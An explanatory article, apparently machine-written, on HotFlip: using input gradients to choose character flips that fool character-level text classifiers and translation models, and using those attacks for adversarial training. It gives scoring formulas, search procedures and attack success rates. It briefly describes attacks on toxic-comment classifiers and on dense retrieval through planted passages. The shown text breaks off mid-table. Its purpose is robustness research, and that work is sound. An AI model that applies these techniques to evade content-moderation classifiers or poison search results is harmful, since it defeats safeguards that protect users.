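# Adversarial Training with Gradient-Selected Character Flips in Text Models

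## Character-level models, adversarial misspellings and adversarial training

Adversarial training with character flips is a method for making text models harder to fool with deliberate misspellings, which can be as small as one changed letter. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of such misspellings fooling a neural network that sorts news by topic. The network put an item about the South African township of Soweto, which was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", under World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the item to Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. A second item, about Gordon Brown and the Labour Party, moved from World (75%) to Business (94%) when "opposition" became "oBposition".

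Such changes barely affect human readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 600 news items by topic, half of them with misspellings that had fooled the network. The median worker got 87.49% of the clean items right and 85.71% of the altered ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right.

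The news items come from AG News, a dataset used in many of the experiments below. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from the titles and descriptions of web news articles. It has 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts, split evenly among four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

### How a character-level model reads text

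A word-level model looks up each word in a table of vectors. A character-level model, whose input is a sequence of single characters, has no such list of words. It starts from an alphabet. Zhang and colleagues used 70 characters, among them the 26 letters and 10 digits, and turned each character of the text into a one-hot vector: 70 slots, with a 1 in the slot of the character present and 0 everywhere else. The word "mood" becomes a grid of 4 rows and 70 columns that holds four 1s. (A character outside the alphabet becomes a row of zeros.)

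Many models next swap each one-hot vector for a shorter vector of learned numbers, the character's embedding. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, write this step as a matrix product, $Z = SE$, where $S$ is the grid of one-hot vectors and $E$ is a table with one row per character of the alphabet. Each row of $S$ contains a single 1, so the product picks the matching row out of $E$. The matrix form is useful later because it has a derivative with respect to $S$, which a table lookup doesn't obviously have.

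The network that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked follows a design by Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*. It handles the text word by word, and the first stage is a set of filters that slide along the characters of each word. If $C$ holds the embeddings of a word's characters as columns, a filter $H$ of width $w$ computes one number for each run of $w$ neighbouring characters, and the model keeps only the largest:

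$$f[i] = \tanh\big(\langle C[:,\, i:i+w-1],\, H\rangle + b\big), \qquad y = \max_i f[i]$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and $b$ is a learned constant. Each filter detects some short string of letters. On "mood", a filter of width three produces one number for "moo" and one for "ood". (This example leaves out the start and end markers that Kim and colleagues add to each word.) On "mooP", the second number is for "ooP" instead. If this changes the larger of the two numbers, the word's feature $y$ changes too. Ebrahimi and colleagues used 1,000 filters of width six on embeddings of 25 numbers, so one flipped letter can change many of a word's features.

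The 1,000 features pass through a highway layer, which blends a transformed copy of its input with the original. The output enters a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and updates its state after each one. A final dense layer turns the state after the last word into a probability for each topic.

Other character-level classifiers leave out the recurrent part. Zhang and colleagues ran six layers of convolutions (the sliding filters just described) over the whole text without dividing it into words, and put three dense layers on top. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher used a simpler classifier that sums the convolution outputs over all positions and applies one linear layer.

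All of these designs can represent any string. A word-level model maps every word outside its vocabulary to one shared "unknown" vector, so "mooP" and "xqzt" would get the same representation. A character-level model computes a separate representation for each, which was supposed to be a strength. Zhang and colleagues hoped that misspellings "may be naturally learnt", though they conceded that their experiments gave no explicit evidence of this. Kim and colleagues gave a supporting example in which the string "looooook", which was not in the training data, had a representation closest to those of "look", "looks", "looked" and "looking".

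Ebrahimi and colleagues found cases where flipping one character moved a word's vector close to those of different words. "Local" became "loral", whose nearest neighbours were "moral" and "coral", and "talk" became "taln", which was near "tall" and "tales". They picked these examples because the original word was no longer among the nearest neighbours, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. Their explanation is still plausible. When every string gets its own vector, the space of word vectors is crowded, and a small change can move a word close to a different one.

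Leading language models rely almost exclusively on subwords, which are frequent chunks of text often longer than one letter, and models that read single bytes still trail them in training efficiency and performance (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026, *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*). A typo can change how a subword model splits a word. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of the multilingual model mBERT, which reads "doctor" as one piece but the typo "doctro" as two, "doc" and "tro". Because the typo changes the length of the input as well as its content, the effect of a single letter is harder to capture with a gradient than in a character-level model.

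### Loss, gradient and the permitted edits

The loss, written $J(x, y)$, measures how wrong a model is on a text $x$ with correct label $y$, and is used both to attack models and to train them. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The model first gave the Soweto item a 57% probability of being World, so the loss was 0.56. After the flip, that probability was at most 5%, so the loss was at least 3.0. An attacker looks for edits that increase the loss.

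The loss can rise while the correct label still has the highest score. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, therefore used a loss equal to the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The model errs once this difference reaches zero.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into the loss. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number goes up a little. Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, and shifts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input, which gives one slope for every slot of every one-hot vector. The Soweto item is 98 characters long, so with a 70-character alphabet there are 6,860 slopes,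 and one backward pass (a single sweep of computation from the loss back to the input) produces all of them. At each position, all but one of the slopes belong to characters that are not there in the text, and HotFlip uses these slopes to estimate how each possible flip would change the loss.

Any claim about robustness also needs a rule for which edits count. The perturbation set of a text is the collection of all edited texts that the attacker may produce from it, and the budget is the largest number of edits allowed per text. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues define the set through the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another:

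$$\mathcal{S}_k(x) = \{x' : d_{\text{lev}}(x, x') \le k\}$$

"Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. With a budget of $k = 1$, the set includes the first three but not "Haloo".

These sets grow fast. Even if the attacker may only flip characters, not insert or delete them, the Soweto item has 98 × 69 = 6,762 variants with one flip and about 22.6 million with two.

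Papers differ in which edits they allow the attacker, and this matters a great deal when comparing their results. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change up to 10% of the characters, which is nine in the Soweto item, but ruled out any edit that produces another word in the vocabulary. "Mood" may become "mooP" but not "moon", because a real word is more likely to change the meaning. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed only one substitute for each character, a neighbour on an American keyboard. Its example, the film-review sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", has 26 letters, so up to three typos give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 variants, few enough to try them all. Withstanding all of these variants is a much weaker result than withstanding arbitrary flips.

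### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send texts to the model and see its outputs. This division is still standard, and *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla language models, uses it and lists HotFlip as white-box. Ebrahimi and colleagues built a black-box attacker for comparison, which tries random character changes and searches greedily among them.

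Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an intermediate case in which the attacker has no direct access to the target network but knows roughly how it is built and what data it was trained on. The attacker can generate adversarial examples on a similar network and hope that they also fool the target.

A defence that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against black-box attackers, since someone with the parameters can also send queries. But a defence that holds against one particular white-box attack may fail against a black-box one. Gradient-based attacks only estimate the effect of an edit, though they need little computation to do so. An attacker who queries the model with one edit at a time can measure the actual effect, and with enough queries can find more damaging edits than one who relies on the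 estimates.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious defence is to add misspelled texts to the training data. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) did this with typos generated without using the model, such as swapped letters, scrambled words and slips to a neighbouring key. The training helped mostly against the kind of typo it contained. A French-to-English model trained on keyboard slips had a BLEU score (which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, from 0 to 100) of 38.88 on new keyboard slips, but 10.56 on swapped letters.

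Adversarial training replaces the random typo with the most harmful one. Mądry and colleagues, who worked on images, gave the idea its usual form. Carried over to text, with the parameters $\theta$ now written into the loss, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}_k(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The formula's inner maximum is an attack on the model, which finds the largest loss that any permitted variant $x'$ of a text $x$ causes. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the texts that the model is likely to receive. The outer minimum is training, which chooses the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

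Suppose a text has only three permitted versions: the original, with a loss of 0.2, and two misspellings, with losses of 0.3 and 2.5. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original, 0.2. Training on a randomly drawn version minimizes the average loss, 1.0. The min-max objective minimizes the largest loss, 2.5. If training reduces that maximum to 0.3, no permitted version of this text has a loss above 0.3.

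In practice the training loop alternates between the two problems. It takes a batch of texts, attacks each one using the model's current parameters, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered texts. Since the update changes the model, the next batch needs a fresh attack. This attack, called the inner adversary, has to be quick because it runs at every step.

If the worst loss in the perturbation set is small, no permitted edit can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. But this guarantee requires finding the worst loss, and for text the trainer generally can't. The set is too large to search in full, and Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that attacking a text classifier is NP-hard even when the classifier is convex, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. So the trainer must approximate the inner maximum. In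 the toy example, if the inner adversary finds the misspelling with a loss of 0.3 and misses the one with a loss of 2.5, the model trains on a harmless misspelling instead of the dangerous one.

Gradient attacks are easier on images than on text because a pixel can change by a small amount, which lets an attacker follow the gradient in small steps. Mądry and colleagues did this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient methods come close to the maximum loss. A text attack can't take such small steps because there are no intermediate values between one letter and another.

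Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, formulate the same min-max objective for large language models. The permitted edits are changes to a harmful request, and the loss measures whether the model complies. They too state that in practice the inner maximisation "is approximated by an adversarial attack". For character-level classifiers, the usual approximation is HotFlip, which both Ebrahimi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used as the inner adversary.

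### Three measures of robustness

Researchers report attack results in several ways, and the figures for the same model can look very different.

| Texts | Original text | After a HotFlip attack | Under every permitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | always right |
| 5–6 | right | right | wrong for at least one edit |
| 7–9 | right | wrong | wrong for at least one edit |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

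Ordinary accuracy is 9 out of 10. The success rate of the attack is the share of originally correct texts that it turns into errors. HotFlip did this to three of nine, so the rate is 33%. Text 10 is excluded because the model already got it wrong. Accuracy under HotFlip is the share of all test texts that the model still gets right after the attack, here 6 out of 10. Exhaustive accuracy, which some papers call oracle accuracy, is the share that the model gets right under every edit in the perturbation set, here 4 out of 10. Measuring it means trying all the edits.

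The first two measures can be converted into each other because accuracy under attack equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate. In the toy set, this is 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6. The conversion is useful because Ebrahimi and colleagues report success rates, while Huang and colleagues report accuracies.

Exhaustive accuracy can never be higher than accuracy under HotFlip for the same perturbation set, because the exhaustive search also tries HotFlip's edits. The gap here comes from texts 5 and 6, where the model has a weakness that HotFlip did not find. For a real model, the gap can be measured only when the perturbation set is small enough to search exhaustively. Even with a single permitted substitute per character, Huang and colleagues could do this on AG News only up to two typos per text.

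## How one gradient scores every possible character edit

Two flips in the same text can have very different effects. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changes the Soweto item's predicted topic and raises the loss from 0.56 to at least 3.0. Ebrahimi (2018), a doctoral dissertation that expands on HotFlip, reports that changing "township" to "townshiq" leaves the item under World, with confidence falling from 57% to 52%, so the loss rises only to 0.65. An attacker could find the damaging flips by running the network on all 6,762 one-flip variants, but HotFlip estimates all their effects from a single backward pass.

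### A flip written as a vector

In the grid of one-hot vectors, the row for the last letter of "mood" has a 1 in the slot for "d". In "mooP" the 1 is in the slot for "P". Subtracting the old row from the new one leaves −1 in the "d" slot, +1 in the "P" slot and zeros elsewhere. The other rows of the two grids are identical, so their differences are all zeros. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the whole difference as a vector, where the flip changes letter $j$ of word $i$ from its present character $a$ to a new character $b$:

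$$\vec{v}_{ijb} = (\vec{0},\dots;(\vec{0},\dots,(0,\dots,-1,0,\dots,1,0)_j,\dots,\vec{0})_i;\vec{0},\dots)$$

Adding this vector to the grid $x$ gives exactly the grid of the flipped text. A small step along the gradient would give a grid with, for example, 0.9 of a "d" and 0.1 of a "P", which isn't the grid of any text.

The gradient predicts what each such step does to the loss. For a small change to the input, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each slope times the change in its number. Write $s_{ij}(c)$ for the slope in the slot of character $c$, that is, the partial derivative of $J$ with respect to that slot. A flip changes only two numbers, one by −1 and the other by +1, so the sum has two terms:

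$$J(x+\vec{v}_{ijb}) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J^{T}\,\vec{v}_{ijb} \;=\; s_{ij}(b) - s_{ij}(a)$$

The middle expression is a directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the input starts to move along $\vec{v}$. The right-hand side is the HotFlip score, which is the slope for the new character minus the slope for the old one. The attacker computes this score for every position and every character and picks the flip with the largest. The score is only a first-order estimate because it treats the slopes as constant over the jump from one character to another.

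Subtracting the old character's slope matters only when the attacker compares flips at different positions. Within one position, every candidate subtracts the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Across positions, the new character's slope alone is a poor guide. The slope for "P" is the rate at which the loss changes when a little "P" is added to the row while the "d" stays at full strength, but a flip also removes the "d". If every slope at one position went up by 5, no score would change, because the increase would cancel in the subtraction.

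*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) counts HotFlip among the methods for explaining a model's predictions, because the highest-scoring edits indicate what would break a prediction.

### The same score from the embeddings

Most implementations never build the one-hot grid. They look up each character's embedding, and the backward pass delivers the gradient with respect to that embedding. The matrix form $Z = SE$ connects the two. Write $e_b$ for the row of $E$ that belongs to character $b$, and $g_p$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $p$. By the chain rule, the slope for character $b$ at position $p$ is $e_b \cdot g_p$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Subtracting the old character's slope gives:

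$$\text{score}(p,\, a \to b) = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_p$$

The score is high when the step from the old embedding to the new one points in a direction that increases the loss. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this score to choose word replacements in the input of translation models, and note that it is equally valid for characters. One matrix multiplication produces all the scores. They found that even with a vocabulary of 40,000 words, this took no more computation than calculating the model's output scores. They also found that their attacks worked better when they kept only the sign of each gradient entry.

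In the embedding form, all 6,860 slopes for the Soweto item can be computed from the embedding table and just 98 × 25 = 2,450 gradient entries, since each embedding has 25 numbers.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the alphabet has three letters, "a", "e" and "t", and the word is "tea". The model's embeddings are (1, 0) for "a", (0, 1) for "e" and (1, −1) for "t". The backward pass returns the gradients (0.4, 0.3) at the first letter of the word, (0.9, 0.7) at the second and (−0.5, 0.6) at the third.

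Each slope is an embedding multiplied by a gradient. At the third letter, the slope for "e" is 0 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the slope for "a" is −0.5. The word has six possible flips:

| Flip | New string | Slope for new letter | Slope for old letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st letter, t → a | aea | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1st letter, t → e | eea | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2nd letter, e → a | taa | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
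| 2nd letter, e → t | tta | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 3rd letter, a → e | tee | 0.6 | −0.5 | **1.1** |
| 3rd letter, a → t | tet | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The attacker picks "tee", with an estimated rise in loss of 1.1. The flip to "taa" has the largest slope in the table, 0.9, but it removes an "e" with a slope of 0.7, so the estimated gain is only 0.2. The embedding form gives the same result for "tee". The step from "a" to "e" is (−1, 1), and its dot product with (−0.5, 0.6) is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A negative score, as for "tta", means the model would probably do better on the altered string.

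### Insertions, deletions and swaps

An inserted letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right. In the grid, this looks like a flip at the point of insertion followed by a flip at every later position, where each letter gives way to its left-hand neighbour. Ebrahimi and colleagues fill up every word to a common length of $n$ characters with padding, and assume at least one padding position at the end, so the last letter has somewhere to go. The score of an insertion is the sum of the scores of all these flips:

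$$s_{ij}(b) - s_{ij}(a) + \sum_{j'=j+1}^{n}\big[s_{ij'}(b') - s_{ij'}(a')\big]$$

Here $a'$ is the character that was at position $j'$ before the insertion, and $b'$ is the one that was just to its left. A deletion works the same way, except that each later letter moves one place to the left and padding replaces the last one. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) adds the swap of two neighbouring letters, which is a pair of flips.

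Long chains add up more terms than single flips, so the raw sums aren't comparable. Each flip puts one −1 and one +1 into the vector, so a chain of $N$ flips has $2N$ entries of size 1, and the length of the vector is $\sqrt{2N}$. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each score by this length. To continue with "tea", suppose that the flip from padding to "a" at the fourth position scores 0.5, and the flip from "a" to padding at the third scores 0.4:

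| Edit | New string | Sum of flip scores | $N$ | Sum divided by $\sqrt{2N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the last letter to e | tee | 1.1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Insert a after t | taea | 0.2 + 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.8 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Swap the last two letters | tae | 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Delete e | ta | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 2 | 0.30 |

In this toy case, the flip beats the insertion only because of the division, but normalisation seems to matter less in real attacks. In the translation paper, neither dividing by the length nor dividing by the sum of absolute entries had much impact.

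The vector view counts edits differently from the Levenshtein distance. An insertion near the start of a long word is one Levenshtein edit but many flips in the grid, while a swap is two of each.

The chains also make insertions and deletions slower to generate. A flip takes one subtraction, but an insertion takes one for every position from the insertion point to the end of the word. Ebrahimi and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of $n$, the maximum word length, and used only flips in their adversarial training for this reason. *White-to-Black* (2019), which trains a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices, also leaves out insertions and deletions, for simplicity. The slowdown looks avoidable, though, because the shifted letters are the same whichever character is inserted. A running total from the end of the word would give the shift term for every position in one pass.

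Flips are also the most effective edit on news topics. Ebrahimi tested each type separately on AG News sentences of up to 25 words:

| Type of edit | Correct classifications turned into errors | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 99.39% | 3.64 |
| Insertions | 82.92% | 3.95 |
| Deletions | 79.26% | 4.69 |

When Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker mix flips, insertions and deletions on AG News, it used flips about 80% of the time, and deletions twice as often as insertions. This is roughly what one would expect from the vectors. With a flip, the attacker chooses both the position and the new letter, and nothing else changes. With an insertion, it chooses one letter, and the word's spelling determines the rest of the changes. With a deletion, it chooses only the position.

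The preference didn't carry over to German-to-English translation, where insertions were the most common choice. Ebrahimi attributes this to the slopes being much larger in the translation experiments, so even the forced flips in a chain added a lot to the estimated loss.

### What the gradient saves

Ranking single flips exactly requires running the model on every altered text. For a text of 300 characters and the 70-character alphabet of Zhang and colleagues, this takes 300 × 69 = 20,700 forward passes. HotFlip needs one forward pass and one backward pass, followed by a matrix product that gives all the slopes. With embeddings of 25 numbers, that product takes 300 × 25 × 70 = 525,000 multiplications, a trivial amount for a modern processor.

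Exact scoring takes even more computation when insertions and deletions are allowed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that a text of $L$ characters has at most $(|V|+1)(2L+1)$ variants within one edit, where $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For the same text, this bound is 42,671. HotFlip still needs two passes, whatever the length of the text or the size of the alphabet.

Ebrahimi timed both approaches on short texts, with an average of 44 characters and an alphabet of 80. Scoring every single-character flip exactly takes about 3,476 forward passes for a text of that length. On texts where one flip was enough to fool the model, the gradient-based search took 0.11 seconds and the exact search took 10.3 seconds. This speedup of about 94 times is far smaller than you would expect from the number of passes, probably because graphics processors can run many forward passes in parallel.

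Choosing flips by the gradient estimate weakens the attack even at the first flip. A single flip fooled the classifier on 59% of the texts when the attacker measured the true loss, and on 34% when it used the gradient. Both attackers eventually fooled the classifier on every text in the sample, but the gradient-based one needed about one more flip on average. The exact search is clearly better for an attacker with enough time, but it would hardly be practical for adversarial training, which needs a new attack on every batch.

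### Edits that make another word

In the worked example, the attacker chose "tee", which scored 1.1. The vocabulary rule of Ebrahimi and colleagues forbids this flip because "tee" is a real word. The best remaining flip is "aea", which scores 0.3. Enforcing the rule takes a lookup in a word list but no extra runs of the model.

When an edit changes what the text means, the model's new answer may be right. The translation paper gives a German example in which one flip turns "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), so a translation model that outputs "nude" has made no mistake. Michel and colleagues generalize this into a criterion that attacks on translation should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. One of their attacks on word-level models replaces words only with scrambled versions that aren't in the vocabulary, such as "Puorquoi" for the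 French "Pourquoi".

The rule is a rough filter, because a string outside the vocabulary can still hide what a reader needs. In one of Ebrahimi's examples, an item about odd things for sale on eBay, "PC museum" became "P\museul". The new string isn't a word, so it passes the rule, but the edit removed the one clear sign that the item belonged under Sci/Tech.

### How human readers coped

The main evidence on whether the edits preserve meaning is the crowd-worker test described earlier, in which median accuracy was only 1.78 points lower on altered items than on clean ones. The items came in equal numbers from the four topics, and at least three workers labelled each one.

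Ebrahimi and colleagues chose only items that the classifier had originally got right, and altered half of them in ways that fooled it. The classifier's accuracy was therefore 100% on the clean half and 0% on the altered half by construction, so it can't be compared fairly with the workers' accuracy. Still, the workers' accuracy dropped only slightly on the altered half, which shows that the edits left most of the evidence for the topic readable.

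Ebrahimi also found that, on each of four altered items, all the workers chose the same wrong label. Three of the four seem ambiguous even without the misspellings. For example, an item about an EU trade dispute with the United States is officially Business, but the workers chose World. Another about "game news" is officially Sci/Tech, but the workers chose Sports. The fourth is the eBay item, where the edits probably misled the workers.

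Naming the topic of a news item is easy, often even without the altered word, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks where each word counts, such as translation. The test also included no altered items that broke the vocabulary rule, so it can't show how much of the readers' success is due to the rule.

### Why the input layer has to read characters

The flip vector depends on an input layer with one row per character, so that changing one letter changes one row. The backward pass then gives a slope for every letter that could go there. In a subword model, each row represents a chunk of text. If "mood" is a single chunk, the input layer has no entry for a "P" in fourth place, so the backward pass gives no slope for that edit.

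The edit can also change the number of rows, as the typo "doctro" did for mBERT. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* that an attacker can't get character gradients from a word-piece model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues likewise describe HotFlip's way of scoring characters as valid only for character-level models, so attacks on word-piece models need other methods.

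The formula works for any one-hot input if the attacker replaces whole units. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a word-level sentiment classifier, using derivatives for every word in the vocabulary. Because swapping "good" for "bad" would change the true sentiment, they required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these constraints, changing one or two words fooled the classifier on only 41 test sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Misspellings give the attacker far more options, because readers can usually recover the original word.

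Researchers still apply the score to the tokens of large language models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding form to choose token replacements in a model's written reasoning, so that a rival who trains a copy on that text gets a worse model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses the score only to shortlist 50 tokens at each position, then runs the model on the shortlisted replacements.

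Some models that read text in small units are larger than the classifiers of 2018. *Byte Language Models* (2026) lists byte-level models starting with ByT5 in 2022. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converts a trained subword model with 27 billion parameters into one that reads single bytes, by replacing only its vocabulary and embeddings. The new model has an input slot for each of the 256 byte values, so the flip vector exists for it too. In English text, where a letter is one byte, a byte flip is a character flip. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes in UTF-8, and flipping one of them gives either a different character or an invalid sequence.

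## Choosing several edits: one-shot, greedy and beam search

One flip is often not enough. In Ebrahimi's timing test, the gradient-guided attack needed more than one flip on 66% of the texts and more than two on 37%. An attacker allowed several flips has to find ones that work well together. Trying every combination is impossible, because a 300-character text with a 70-character alphabet has more than $10^{96}$ variants with exactly 30 flips.

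One backward pass can't reliably choose several edits, because its scores are computed on the unedited text. Changing one letter changes the gradients for the others, especially in the same word, because the network's filters process neighbouring letters together. The procedures below differ mainly in how often they recompute the gradient.

### All edits from one gradient

A one-shot search runs the model forward and backward once and uses that gradient to choose all the edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues use two versions. In their classifier paper, they score every flip in the text, sort the scores, and apply the top $r$ flips at once. In their translation paper, they pick the best edit for each word and apply all of these together, so the budget equals the number of words. The second version saves some time because it doesn't sort scores across the whole text.

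The top-$r$ version can waste edits by putting too many in one word. The per-word version avoids this, but it edits every word, including words that hardly affect the prediction.

An invented example shows the difference. The text is "team wins", the budget is two flips, and the attacker considers only three of them:

| Current text | True loss | Score for team → tqam | Score for team → teaw | Score for wins → wint |
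|---|---|---|---|---|
| team wins | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| tqam wins | 1.2 | – | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| teaw wins | 2.0 | −0.7 | – | 0.7 |

The top-$r$ search uses only the scores in the first row. It applies the two flips with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, both in "team", and gets "tqaw wins". This is a poor choice because, as the other rows show, once one letter of "team" is wrong, changing the other adds little to the loss or even lowers it. If the second-step scores are accurate, the loss ends up at 1.3. The per-word search picks the best flip in each word and gets "tqam wint", with a loss of 2.1.

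### A new gradient after every edit

Greedy search makes one edit at a time:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current text.
2. Stop if the predicted label has changed or the budget is used up.
3. Score every permitted edit, apply the one with the highest score, and go back to step 1.

In the example, greedy search first chooses "tqam". When it recomputes the scores, "teaw" has dropped to 0.1, so it picks "wint". It misses "teaw", which would have been the better first flip, because the gradient overrated "tqam" and underrated "teaw".

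Beam search guards against this by keeping several candidate texts, and the number it keeps, $b$, is the beam width:

1. Start with the original text as the only candidate.
2. Run the model forward and backward on each candidate, and stop if one of them fools it.
3. Score every permitted edit to every candidate.
4. Keep the $b$ best edited texts as the new candidates, and go back to step 2 until the budget is used up.

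Beam search with $b = 1$ is greedy search. Ebrahimi also limited the attack to one changed character per word, which made the search faster.

### What the searches cost

Beam search needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes, because each of the $r$ steps processes $b$ candidates. An exact beam search ranks edits by the true loss, so it must run the model on every possible flip of every candidate. For $L$ characters and an alphabet of size $|V|$, this takes on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes. For a 300-character text, a budget of 10% of the characters gives $r = 30$. With $b = 10$ and 70 characters in the alphabet, the costs are:

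| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy | 30 | 30 |
| Beam, ranked with gradients | 300 | 300 |
| Beam, ranked by true loss | 6,300,000 | 0 |

These are upper limits, since a search that succeeds early stops early.

The measured gap in running time is smaller than the gap in passes, but it grows with the number of edits. Ebrahimi's exact search took an average of 705 seconds on texts where it needed three or more edits, while the gradient-based search took 2.7 seconds on texts where it needed that many. The exact search used a beam width of five, and the gradient-based search used a width of ten to make up for its less reliable scores. With a width of five, the gradient-based search was about 400 times faster than the exact one overall, but it failed on a few texts.

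### Two ways to rank the candidates

Beam search has to compare edits to different texts, and the two 2018 papers do this differently. Write $\text{est}(c \mid x)$ for the first-order estimate of what edit $c$ does to the loss of text $x$. Let $x_1$ be the text after the first edit and $x_2$ the text after the second. For a path of three edits, the classifier paper adds up the estimates along the way:

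$$\text{est}(c_1 \mid x_0) + \text{est}(c_2 \mid x_1) + \text{est}(c_3 \mid x_2)$$

The translation paper takes the true loss after two edits and adds only the estimate for the third:

$$J(x_2) + \text{est}(c_3 \mid x_2)$$

The second rule needs no extra computation, because the search already runs the model forward on $x_2$ to get the next gradient, and that pass also gives the loss.

Ebrahimi and colleagues say that the second rule performed better, but give neither figures nor a reason. The path sum probably did worse because it adds up the errors of all its estimates, ten of them after ten edits, while the second rule replaces all but the last estimate with a measurement. These errors are sizeable. On German test sentences, the estimated and true rises in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean that the gradient put them in exactly the right order.

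In the "team wins" example, a beam of width two keeps both "tqam wins" and "teaw wins" after the first step. The path sums are then 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 for "tqam wint" and 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 for "teaw wint", so beam search ends with the same text as greedy search. Under the second rule, the sums are 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 and 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.7, so beam search chooses "teaw wint", the better attack.

An attacker can also use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on every edit on the list. Recent attacks on models that read units larger than letters do this. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses a beam of 50 texts to search for sentences that are hard to translate. The search samples 64 shortlisted edits for each text, which makes about 3,200 candidates per step, and ranks them by the real objective. It also adds 15 random candidates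 so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) describes an attack on search engines that shortlists 100 replacement tokens and repeats the procedure up to 5,000 times per planted passage. One 50-token passage took about four hours on one graphics processor, mostly because the attack computed a separate gradient for each search query it targeted. Averaging the queries first cut this to 15 minutes.

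### How often the attack succeeds

The main test of HotFlip's strength is on the AG News classifier, before any adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set, using beam search with a width of ten and changing up to 10% of each text's characters. Even when success required the model to give a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts.

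The attack rarely needed its whole budget. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, which would be about four letters in the Soweto item. Ebrahimi reports that the average rose to 5.28% at a threshold of 0.9, and that 30% of the successful attacks needed only one or two edits. On the full test set, with only flips allowed and no confidence threshold, the success rate was 98.16%.

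Greedy search did worse than beam search, especially when the model had to be confident in its wrong answer. With as many random changes as HotFlip made, the success rate at 0.5 confidence was only 2.7%. Ebrahimi then ran the beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient, which raised the rate to 6.2%. The search procedure therefore achieves little without the gradient. The black-box attacker that queried the model with random character changes was also far weaker than HotFlip.

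How much the beam adds over greedy search depends on the text. In *White-to-Black*, Gil and colleagues attacked a classifier of toxic comments and counted the flips needed to make it call a toxic comment harmless:

| Attacker | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, easier 85% | Time per comment (distilled attacker = 1) |
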